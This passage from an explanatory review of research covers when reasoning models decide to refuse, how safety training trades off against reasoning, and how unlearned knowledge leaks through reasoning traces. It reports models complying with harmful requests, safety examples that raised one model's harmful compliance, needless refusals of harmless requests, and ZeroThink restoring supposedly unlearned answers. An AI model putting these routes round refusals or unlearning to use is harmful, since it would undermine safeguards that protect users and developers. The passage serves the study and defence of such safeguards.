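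An instruction-tuned model has to refuse or comply almost at once, because its first words ("Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can") are already part of the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) cites two earlier findings consistent with this: safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity.

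Whether a reasoning model refuses a request could be determined before its reasoning trace begins, during the trace, or when the answer starts. If the prompt x alone determines it, p(refusal | x, r) is the same for every trace r, and all traces for one request should lead to the same outcome. If one trace leads to a refusal and another to full compliance, something in the trace made the difference.

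Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four open models with 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace. An automated grader, given only the request and the answer, scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The researchers measured how much the scores varied across all answers to a request, and how much they varied among answers from the same trace.

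| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the variation in scores for the two models distilled from R1 and nearly eliminated it for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's scores varied little to begin with, because it refused most of the requests regardless of the trace. A finished trace also contains the model's conclusion, so this comparison can't show which part of the trace mattered.

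Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how early in a trace the outcome is determined, using 32 requests per model on which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled more gradually.

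For one request about fraud, the distilled Llama model's average compliance score was 0.98 with one opening sentence and 0.00 with another that meant nearly the same thing. The first sentence presented the task as the model's own problem, while the second noted that somebody was asking for it. The distilled Qwen model scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two sentences. Both models learned from R1's traces, so they may have inherited this link between wording and compliance from R1, but nobody tested the sentences on R1.

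### What a probe finds before the trace

Other evidence places the decision even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict from the first token of the trace whether the model would eventually refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Given a random refusal and a random compliance, the probe scored the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, given only the text of the first token, did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the trace began.

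Accurately predicting a refusal with a probe doesn't prove that the model has decided before it starts reasoning. Models usually refuse plainly harmful requests and answer plainly harmless ones, so a probe could score well by detecting how harmful a request looks, even if the reasoning trace determines the outcome in borderline cases.

Ri and colleagues therefore also cut traces short. They kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each trace, sampled eight answers from each piece, and measured disagreement as

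4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse. The value is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one answer differs from the other seven, it is 0.44. The average was below 0.2 with only a fifth of the trace, so for most of these pieces all eight answers must have agreed. But this compares answers from the same piece with one another. They could all agree after a fifth of the trace and still differ from the answer that the full trace would have produced.

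A sentence-level test partly fills that gap. Three other models labelled every sentence in 2,000 traces from each model tested as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance. For each switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of answers already went one way. A trace can therefore read like a debate about whether to help when the outcome is nearly certain. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text.

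The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point of decision only in requests where the trace was known to affect the outcome. Together, the results suggest that in most cases the prompt determines whether the model refuses, but that in borderline cases the outcome can depend on the opening of the trace or, in GPT-OSS-20B, on more of it.

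### Shortening the trace

In early 2025, thinking itself seemed to make models less safe. Jiang and colleagues found that models in the R1 family produced many unsafe traces before safe answers, and that their responses were safer when ZeroThink or LessThink cut the thinking short. LessThink replaces the opening of the trace, which often determines whether the distilled Llama model refuses or complies, so this may be part of why it worked.

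Later results show that the effect depends on the model. Ri and colleagues compared answers with and without thinking, sampling 32 of each per request. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, for both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

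For the first three models, skipping the trace would make harmful requests succeed less often but cause more needless refusals. For GPT-OSS-20B, it would remove some of the protection. Tests that use only harmful requests can't detect needless refusals, so they make ZeroThink look better than it is. An empty trace has the clear advantage that it can't contain a harmful method. However, it can also hide knowledge that unlearning has failed to remove, so a safe result with ZeroThink is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

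Longer thinking also made responses safer in tests by Jiang and colleagues. But when Ri and colleagues extended reasoning traces past their natural end, outcomes stayed as fixed as before.

### Comparing reasoning models with their counterparts

If thinking made little difference to most outcomes, the training that produces reasoning may matter more. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, to instruction-tuned models of the same size and family.

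- Three s1.1 models, which learned by imitating curated reasoning traces, had Qwen2.5-Instruct models as their counterparts.
- Three models classed as products of reinforcement learning were DeepScaleR-1.5B, paired with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, paired with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.
- Four models distilled from R1 were paired with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

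The tests covered harmful requests, toxic language, stereotypes, moral judgement, privacy and questions about recent events. Several used both neutral instructions and hostile ones that pushed the model to misbehave. The graders assessed only final answers.

| Average result | Instruction-tuned | s1.1 | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
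| Toxicity score, told to avoid toxic text | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

Kini and colleagues report that the safety score, the share of harmful requests a model didn't fulfil, fell from 80% for the instruction-tuned models to 20% for the distilled ones. They report this comparison only for distillation. The distilled models leaked less personal data than the instruction-tuned models in every condition.

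The table's instruction-tuned column averages all five baselines, but each group of reasoning models has counterparts among only some of them, so the averages are less well matched than the individual pairs. Subtracting each model's own baseline changes the order of the groups. With neutral instructions, toxicity rises by 21.7 points for reinforcement learning, 18.0 for s1.1 and 0.3 for distillation. Individual distilled models differed much more from their counterparts, with Qwen 7B scoring 16.9 points lower and Llama 8B scoring 11.5 points higher.

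Some of the recorded refusals may be failures to answer in the required format. The smallest s1.1 model was recorded as refusing every harmless moral question, all of which asked for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong". When the prompt included five solved examples, its refusal rate fell to zero. Examples would be unlikely to change the model's behavior so completely if it had become too cautious, so it had probably failed to give its verdict in the required form.

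The word "preserve" in the paper's title also implies that the reasoning model once had its counterpart's safety training. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek built its distilled 8B model from plain Llama-3.1-8B and its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and documented no safety-specific training for either. The drop from 80% to 20% still matters to anyone choosing between the models, but much of it may be because the distilled models never had safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues do cite more direct evidence of erosion from Yong and Bach, who found that models trained further on harmless tasks such as mathematics could reason themselves into complying with harmful requests.

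Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from a broad shift in what the model writes. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. For a trace r and an answer y, it splits into two parts:

D(r, y) = D(r) + E_r[D(y | r)]

The first part of the divergence measures how much the traces change. The second measures how much the answers change given the same trace, averaged over the traces that the reasoning model writes. The total can therefore be large even if the step from trace to answer hasn't changed. On questions about recent events, the smallest s1.1 model, which also had the worst refusal problem, had a divergence of 294 from its baseline, compared with 8 for the reinforcement-learning model and 12 for the distilled one. But the divergence adds up over tokens, so a model that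 writes long traces will score high even when each token differs only slightly. Kini and colleagues present a high divergence as a warning sign and don't claim that it causes the refusal problem.

### The safety tax

A developer can train refusals back in, but the model may then reason less well. Huang and colleagues (2025) called this loss the safety tax. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured it for several training methods, including their own, AltTrain. The reasoning score below averages three mathematics tests and one coding test.

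| Model and safety training | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B, none | 82.2% | 0% | 72.6 |
| Direct refusal, 1,000 examples | 6.8% | 29.2% | 55.8 |
| SafeChain data, 40,000 examples | 70.3% | 0.8% | 62.0 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 21.3% | 30.0% | 71.2 |
| AltTrain, 1,000 examples | 14.3% | 31.6% | 69.5 |
| R1-distilled 32B, none | 82.5% | 0% | 76.0 |
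| Direct refusal, 1,000 examples | 6.7% | 15.6% | 75.7 |
| AltTrain, 1,000 examples | 3.7% | 11.2% | 78.0 |

Direct refusal replaces the whole trace with a short statement that the model should not answer. It made the 7B model much safer but lowered its average reasoning score by 16.8 points, mostly because its coding score fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. With the same data, the 32B model lost 0.3 points, and the 1.5B, 8B and 14B models lost between 0.7 and 4.0 points. Making a model safer therefore does not always reduce its reasoning by the same amount. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two in the average mean little.

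Needless refusals are a more consistent side effect. The untrained models refused almost no harmless requests, mainly because they refused almost nothing. Every method that sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests also made the models refuse some harmless ones.

Jiang and colleagues built the SafeChain data from R1 traces that a safety filter had approved. Training on it barely changed harmful compliance in these tests. The tests come from In and colleagues, who were comparing SafeChain with their own competing method, but their explanation is plausible because approved R1 traces still teach a model to reason the way R1 does.

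### Adding a safety check to the trace

In and colleagues argue that reasoning models comply with harmful requests because of the order in which they usually reason. A typical trace restates the task and then solves it, which suits mathematics but leads the model to an answer even when the task is harmful. The models seem to comply even though they can identify the harm. When asked to classify requests, both reasoning and instruction-tuned models identified harmful ones almost perfectly, yet the reasoning models complied with such requests far more often. In one trace, a model described the requested email as unethical and illegal, and then wrote it because the user had asked.

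AltTrain teaches a reasoning model to check whether a request is harmful before working out an answer. The trace first restates the request in one sentence, then judges in another whether it is harmful. If it is, the trace ends there. Otherwise the model reasons as usual. Training uses about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and fine-tuning an 8B model takes about an hour on one GPU. In the efficiency test, the trained models used an average of 69 tokens per query, so the trace of a refusal has little room for harmful detail.

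The results support In and colleagues' method better than their theory. When they removed the harm judgement from the training data, the 7B model's compliance rose from 14.3% to 31.5%, still far below the original 82.2%. Much of the improvement must therefore come from other parts of the data, perhaps from the many examples that simply stop. They describe the opening restatement as essential, but removing it cut the 7B model's harmful compliance to 1.7% and its needless refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%. The 7B model's reasoning score barely changed, though the 8B model's fell from 59.8 to 56.3.

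The balance of examples mattered at least as much as the order of the steps. The 7B and 8B models refused about 84% of harmless test requests when the training data contained no harmless requests. When it contained 500, both models complied with more than 73% of harmful test requests. With a larger set of 3,000 examples, both models refused only 2.4% of harmless requests, while the 7B model complied with 10.4% of harmful ones and the 8B model with 4.7%.

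R1-ACT, a related method from 2025, also trains a model to assess harmfulness within its trace. But in an independent test with harder requests, Ri and colleagues found that it increased needless refusals in all four of their models and harmful compliance in three.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, gives the model a written policy to reason about. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to recall the relevant safety rules and apply them in its trace. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards its responses based on another model's assessment, which takes safety into account. Reasoning about the rules is meant to help because they can distinguish requests that look alike, such as a question about how a poison works and a request for help using it.

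GPT-OSS-20B had this training, and it shows in the traces. In one example, the model identified the request as a prohibited type of advice under its policy and concluded that it must refuse, without writing out any of the method. GPT-OSS-20B also had the lowest compliance score in the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Ri and colleagues found the same on their harder requests:

| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Usual effect of thinking |
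|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

Each step down the table brings fewer harmful replies and more needless refusals, so part of the difference is that some models refuse more requests of both kinds. Adding the two error rates gives a rough check, because a model that refused at random would total 100% however often it refused. Qwen3-8B totals 92.9% and GPT-OSS-20B totals 71.4%. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B is the best of the four at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it still makes many mistakes. Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult harmful requests, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

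Results from one model can't show how much of this is due to deliberative alignment. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the distilled models and had extensive reinforcement learning, and no version without the policy training is available for comparison. The probe also predicted the model's refusals well from the first token, so the policy reasoning in a trace may often justify a decision the model would have made anyway. That reasoning may still have been useful in training, if it taught the model to recognize which requests to refuse without reasoning about them first.

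### Small open models and frontier models

The evidence that reasoning harms safety comes mostly from small open models, many of them distilled. Their developers trained them mainly to reproduce good reasoning and did little to teach them when to refuse. It is fairly clear that anyone who deploys one of these models should assume it refuses less than an instruction-tuned model of the same size, and should test it on both harmful and harmless requests.

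The evidence that reasoning helps comes from models whose developers trained safety and reasoning together. GPT-OSS-20B is the closest public example, but it is small, and none of these four studies tested a proprietary frontier model. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work from OpenAI in which more computation while answering made models more robust to hostile prompts. Outsiders can't easily check such claims on GPT-6 Astra because they can't edit its raw traces or turn off its reasoning. Frontier models probably behave more like GPT-OSS-20B than like a distilled model, but this is a guess based on similar training methods.

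Safety training that helps one type of model can make the other less safe. On Qwen3-8B, Ri and colleagues found that STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of policy-based reasoning, reduced harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised needless refusals from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same examples raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%, perhaps because they overwrote the more careful reasoning that OpenAI had trained. These safety examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-OSS-20B so much harmful knowledge, so it must already have had most of it while it was refusing.

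## Why unlearning the answer leaves knowledge in the reasoning

A model that refuses to answer a question usually still has the relevant knowledge. Machine unlearning goes further than refusal training by changing the weights so that chosen information no longer influences the model.

### What unlearning asks for

Privacy law gives developers one reason to make a model unlearn information. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand, in some circumstances, that a company erase their personal data, and a model may already have learned from it. Copyright is another reason, since authors have sued OpenAI for training on their books. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as methods for making biological weapons, because a determined user can get past a model's refusals.

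Suppose a developer has to remove a model's knowledge of an invented novelist, Ilse Varno, whose first novel, *Saltmarsh*, won the Quillon Prize. The forget set, D_f, contains the training examples about Varno. The retain set, D_r, contains examples on which the model should behave as before, ideally including other novelists, since unlearning is most likely to damage what the model knows about them. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on D_f. Retraining from scratch without D_f would produce such a model, but it would be far too expensive to do for every request.

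Most methods therefore adjust the finished model. Wang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the general objective as

minimise over θ: ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + γ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model loses the unwanted information, and the retain loss ℓ_r rises as its behaviour on other material drifts. The positive coefficient γ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If γ is too small, the model forgets much else along with Varno, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets her at all.

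### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Ordinary training makes the text in the training set more probable. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

ℓ_f = average over D_f of log p(y | x)

where x is a question and y the text to forget. This loss has no floor. Reducing the probability of "the Quillon Prize" from one in a billion to one in two billion lowers it by exactly as much as reducing it from one in 10 to one in 20. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the changes spread to weights that other text depends on. Researchers call the result catastrophic collapse. Two common variants add a retain loss. Gradient difference continues ordinary training on D_r, while KL minimisation penalises the model for departing from its original predictions there. Neither says what the model should write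 about Varno instead, a gap that *GUARD* (2026) blames for brittle forgetting that reaches only the answer.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO to prevent the collapse. Preference training normally shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same question. NPO keeps only the worse one, which is the text to forget. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the loss as

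ℓ_f = (2/β) · average over D_f of log(1 + ρ^β), where ρ = p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

The ratio ρ compares the text's current probability with its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive setting. Because this loss can't fall below zero, training has somewhere to stop, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives as the reason for its stability. Differentiating the loss shows how hard NPO pushes on each example, compared with gradient ascent:

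push = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

At the start, ρ and the push are both 1, as in gradient ascent. The push weakens as the text becomes less probable, at a rate that depends on β. Once the text's probability has fallen to a millionth of its original value, the push is still about 0.40 with β = 0.1, but practically zero with β = 0.9. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. Its two losses are

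ℓ_f = average over D_f of ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖²

ℓ_r = average over D_r of ‖M_θ(x) − M_θ₀(x)‖²

M_θ(x) is the activity in one intermediate layer while the model reads text x, θ₀ stands for the original weights, u is a random vector and c sets its size. The first loss pulls the activity on forget-set text towards the random vector, so that later layers receive noise instead of a representation of Varno. The second keeps the activity on other text close to its original value. Researchers often prefer RMU to NPO for removing hazardous knowledge because RMU damages the model's general abilities less.

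### What a reasoning model adds

All these losses act only on the text in the forget set. For a model that answers directly, a set of questions and answers about Varno covers most of what it would write about her. A reasoning model also writes a trace, and the forget set may contain nothing like it.

Unlearning therefore has to remove the targeted knowledge from the trace as well as the answer. *REDaCT* (2026) extends this requirement to information that a reader could reconstruct indirectly from the trace. Wang and colleagues add that the model must still be able to reason afterwards. They measure reasoning ability separately from general knowledge, since a model can keep most of its facts and still lose the ability to work through a mathematics problem.

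Traces are harder to clean than answers partly because they are longer. Suppose a trace has 50 steps and each step independently has a 1% chance of giving away the Quillon Prize. The chance that at least one step does so is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395

so about 39% of traces would leak somewhere, against 1% of one-step answers. To bring the rate for whole traces down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.02%. Real steps aren't independent. A trace that has named the prize once will probably name it again, which concentrates the leaks in fewer traces. With the same 1% risk per step, the share of leaking traces could be anywhere from 1%, if the leaks always came together, to 50%, if no trace ever leaked twice.

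Training can also leave the trace out of the loss. Unlearning that scores only the answer lowers p(y | x, r), the probability of answer y after trace r, for the traces in the forget set, but it doesn't directly change p(r | x), the probability that the model writes those traces. Both probabilities depend on the same weights, so the traces may change as a side effect, but the loss doesn't require this. A model can reach a low loss while its trace still contains everything about Varno and her prize, as long as its answer declines to name the prize.

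### What remained after RMU and NPO

Wang and colleagues tested the older methods on two models distilled from R1. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with biology articles as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the traces. It received the question, the correct answer and the trace, and returned a number from 1 to 4. A question about Varno's prize with four options shows what the levels mean:

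| Level | What the trace contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetition, or nothing relevant | The model rambles about prizes in general |
| 2 | Knowledge relevant to the question | "Varno's first novel was *Saltmarsh*" |
| 3 | A wrong option correctly ruled out | "The Harrow Medal is only for poets" |
| 4 | Support for the correct option | "This sounds like the Quillon Prize" |

Only level 1 counts as success. After RMU, 19.7% of the Llama model's traces were at levels 2 to 4. The last column of the table below averages scores on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

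| Model and method | Traces at levels 2–4 | Correct answers on WMDP | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| RMU with ZeroThink | 18.9% | 30.8% | 48.2% |
| RMU with a penalty on reflection words | 19.6% | 31.0% | 46.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% |
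| RMU with ZeroThink | 27.5% | 30.8% | 47.4% |
| RMU with a penalty on reflection words | 28.3% | 30.9% | 44.0% |

RMU removed knowledge from the traces, but less thoroughly than from the answers. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, it removed 84% of the Llama model's advantage over guessing and 89% of the Qwen model's. It reduced the number of leaking traces by 73% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

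Some of the remaining leaks may be due to luck. If forced to choose, a model with no information about Varno would pick the right prize a quarter of the time, and it would correctly rule out a wrong one more often. The judge would put either kind of trace above level 1. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the sample outputs that Wang and colleagues print, in which the trace gives an accurate reason for the right option but the final answer names a different one.

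NPO damaged the models in another way. After NPO, the Qwen model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. GPQA Diamond is also multiple choice, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. The zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

### Why blocking the words of reasoning did not help

Wang and colleagues then tried to stop the leaks by discouraging the model from thinking about the forgotten subject. Reasoning models often link their steps with words such as "wait", "but", "hmm" and "however". The researchers added a penalty to the RMU objective:

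ℓ = Σ_i log p(reflection word | x up to segment i, opening think tag)

Minimising this makes the model less likely to write a reflection word after reading part of a forget-set text. The Llama model's leak rate fell only from 19.7% to 19.6%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 86.4% to 80.0%.

Their explanation is that the penalty applied in the wrong context. It acted on reflection words that follow short pieces of the forget data, but models tend to write those words after reasoning for some time. A simpler problem is that reflection words carry no information about the forgotten subject, so a model can write "Varno won the Quillon Prize" without writing "wait".

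ZeroThink, which forces an empty trace, helped only slightly. In the sample outputs, the model still reasoned, but after the closing tag. Wang and colleagues graded that text as reasoning, although its position makes it part of the final answer. They suggest that empty tags suppress reasoning well in mathematics and coding but much less well in subjects such as biology, where answers often need little working.

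### R-TOFU's invented authors

WMDP tests real knowledge, so nobody can say exactly which texts taught it to the model or what the model would be like without them. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, avoided this problem by building on TOFU, an earlier benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. No model could have known the answers before the researchers taught them. TOFU has no reasoning traces, and asking a reasoning model to supply them would fail, because it has never heard of these authors. Yoon and colleagues built them in four steps:

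1. They drew up a list of 200 well-known real authors to match the invented ones.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 4,000 questions so that it asked about the corresponding real author.
3. DeepSeek-R1 answered the rewritten questions, and the researchers collected its traces.
4. GPT-4o wrote a trace for each original question, using the invented facts and imitating the style of R1's trace about the real author.

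One question is which award the invented author Xin Lee Williams received for the book *The City That Crumbled*. The trace has five steps. The first mentions that Williams has won several awards, and each of the other four names the Northern Star Award, one of them after a "Wait". The answer names it once. An unlearning method has to remove the award from all four steps, because a reader can learn it from any one of them.

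Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the R1-distilled Llama 8B for 10 passes through the whole dataset so that it learned both the traces and the answers. They then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (40, 200 or 400 questions). They tested it on those questions and on questions about the invented authors it was meant to remember, real authors and general facts.

### Measuring what the model has forgotten

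Four measures apply to the final answers:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | How many of the correct answer's words appear in the output, in the same order |
| Token entropy | How varied the output's wording is; a low value means repetition |
| Cosine similarity | How close in meaning the outputs are before and after unlearning |
| Entailment score | How often the correct answer follows from the output, according to a separate language model |

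For the forget set, Yoon and colleagues leave out token entropy, subtract each of the other scores from 1 so that higher means more forgotten, and combine them with a harmonic mean. Low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so a method that fails on one measure scores poorly overall even if it does well on the others. For example, if the three inverted scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is about 0.25.

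ROUGE scores after unlearning have to be compared with the model's score before fine-tuning. Before it was fine-tuned on the invented authors, the model already scored 0.40 on the forget set, presumably because a fluent wrong answer shares many words with the right one. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.74. A score of 0.40 after unlearning would therefore be consistent with the model retaining no knowledge of the invented authors.

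Traces need different treatment, because a model can keep all the steps of its reasoning and write them in another order. Yoon and colleagues match each step of the original trace with the most similar step of the new one and average the results:

S = (1/m) · Σ_i max_j sim(g_i, s_j)

Here g_1 to g_m are the original steps, s_j are the new ones and sim is either ROUGE or cosine similarity. Take an original trace about Varno with three steps of five words each:

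- "Varno grew up in Karsholm"
- "her first novel was Saltmarsh"
- "it won the Quillon Prize"

Suppose that after unlearning, the model writes the same three steps in reverse order. ROUGE on the whole text counts only words in matching order, so it can match just one step, or 5 of the 15 words. The score is 0.33, and most of the trace appears to be gone. Comparing the traces step by step gives a score of 1.00, because every original step has an exact counterpart. In a real example from *R-TOFU*, the whole-text score was 0.38 and the step-by-step score was 0.52.

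Now suppose the model has truly forgotten the prize and replaces the last step with "it won some prize once". Three of the five words still match, so that step scores 0.6 and the average is (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87. The trace looks almost intact by word overlap, although the one fact that mattered is gone. Yoon and colleagues therefore add GPT-4o as a judge. It receives the question, the correct answer and the new trace, and returns a grade from 0.00 (complete forgetting) to 1.00 (full retention). The trace score combines this grade with the two step-by-step measures, in the same way as the answer score.

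By these measures, training on answers alone leaves the trace largely unchanged. The results below are for the smallest forget set. For the last row, the researchers replaced each answer with a statement such as "I don't know" and excluded the trace from the loss.

| Training on the answer only | Answer forgotten | Trace forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gradient difference | 0.37 | 0.17 |
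| KL minimisation | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last row is the clearest case of a method that removed the answer but left the trace intact. When 5% of the data was to be forgotten, it scored 0.77 for the answer and 0.004 for the trace. The first three methods hardly removed the answers either, partly because Yoon and colleagues reported each method at the last epoch before the model's general usefulness fell below a fixed level. *R-TOFU* also tests a remedy, which is to train on the traces themselves.

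*ShadowBench* (2026) found a similar gap over time. When its researchers tried to make a model forget a public figure, word overlap with the correct answers collapsed after one epoch, but the person's name kept appearing in the traces until the model as a whole began to break down. The researchers also took 50 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, which *ShadowBench* considers direct evidence that the model needs the name to retrieve the facts. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only questions the model had already answered correctly, and it would probably have missed some of them on any second attempt.

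### Forgotten answers that came back

Yoon and colleagues also tested their unlearned models with ZeroThink and with LessThink, which replaces the trace with a short statement that the question needs little thought. With normal reasoning, the models' ROUGE scores on the answers targeted for unlearning fell steadily during training. With the trace cut short, the scores fell more slowly and in some cases ended up higher than with normal reasoning. One model, which had learned to write a brief refusal in both its trace and its answer, seemed to have unlearned everything by the fourth epoch but still scored highly with ZeroThink and LessThink.

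If an answer about Varno returns when ZeroThink skips the trace, the weights must still hold it, since nothing in the prompt supplies it. Unlearning changed what the model does by default. In the notation above, it greatly raised p(r | x) for refusing traces and made the answer improbable after them. It did little to p(y | x, r) when r is empty, because the model never trained on that case during unlearning.

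A refusal scores near zero on ROUGE because it shares almost no words with the correct answer, while a confident wrong answer scores around 0.40. ZeroThink could therefore raise ROUGE just by making the model answer instead of refusing, so only a score well above 0.40 is good evidence that the model has recovered the fact. Cosine similarity shows the same pattern, but it compares the model's outputs with its earlier ones, so an answer in the old style could raise it too.

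ZeroThink had the opposite effect in some of the earlier work, where it made R1 models' responses safer. The difference comes from what the training had acted on. An empty trace removes the reasoning that leads some models to harmful answers, but if a model has learned to reach refusals through its reasoning, the empty trace removes the refusals too.

### Two runs with opposite results

In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether a leaking trace and a clean answer prove that the weights still hold the fact and that only the answer has changed. They taught the R1-distilled Qwen 7B about 60 invented authors, each with a short biography and a distinctive phrase, and trained it to restate the biography in its trace. They then applied NPO to the answers only. Afterward, they gave the model the first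 six tokens of an author's phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the trace and in the answer.

After the longest unlearning run, the whole phrase appeared in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers, down from 100% of both. For 14 authors, the phrase appeared only in the trace, and for 12 of them the answer repeated the words of the prompt and stopped. For the invented novelist Zephyr Okonkwo, the trace gave her birthplace, her birth date and the prize her first novel had won, but the answer broke off after the novel's title because NPO had trained the model to stop there.

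The researchers then kept the weights fixed and either replaced the trace with a short opening that named the author but not the phrase, or removed the trace entirely. They did the same for a second model, made the same way from a different random seed.

| Trace | Whole phrase in the answer, first run | Whole phrase in the answer, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 60% | 68% |
| Short opening without the phrase | 37% | 100% |
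| Empty | 20% | 98% |

In the second run, the weights clearly still held the phrases, and the model's own traces were interfering with its answers. The first run is harder to interpret. The answers may have depended on facts copied from the trace, or the model may have performed worse with a trace it hadn't written. When the researchers gave it the first six tokens of a phrase and scored its preference for each later one, its top choice was correct at least 90% of the time, even with an empty trace. That suggests much of the phrase survived. But Li, Fan and Zhuang don't count this as evidence because they had no comparison in which the opening belonged to the wrong author.

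The gap between trace and answer was positive in both runs, at 23 and 18 percentage points, but removing the trace had opposite effects, so the gap alone doesn't show where the knowledge is stored. A positive gap still means that the trace leaks knowledge, which is enough to fail the definition of unlearning for a reasoning model. To learn about the weights, an evaluator also has to change the trace, measure the effect on the answer, and repeat the test on more than one training run.

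In the same study, older methods damaged more than the knowledge they were meant to remove. All the longer runs of gradient ascent removed the phrases completely from both traces and answers, but only because the model had collapsed. NPO reduced accuracy on 60 general-knowledge questions from 72% to 47%. When asked for the largest mammal, one unlearned model gave the name of an invented author.

### Profiles with pictures

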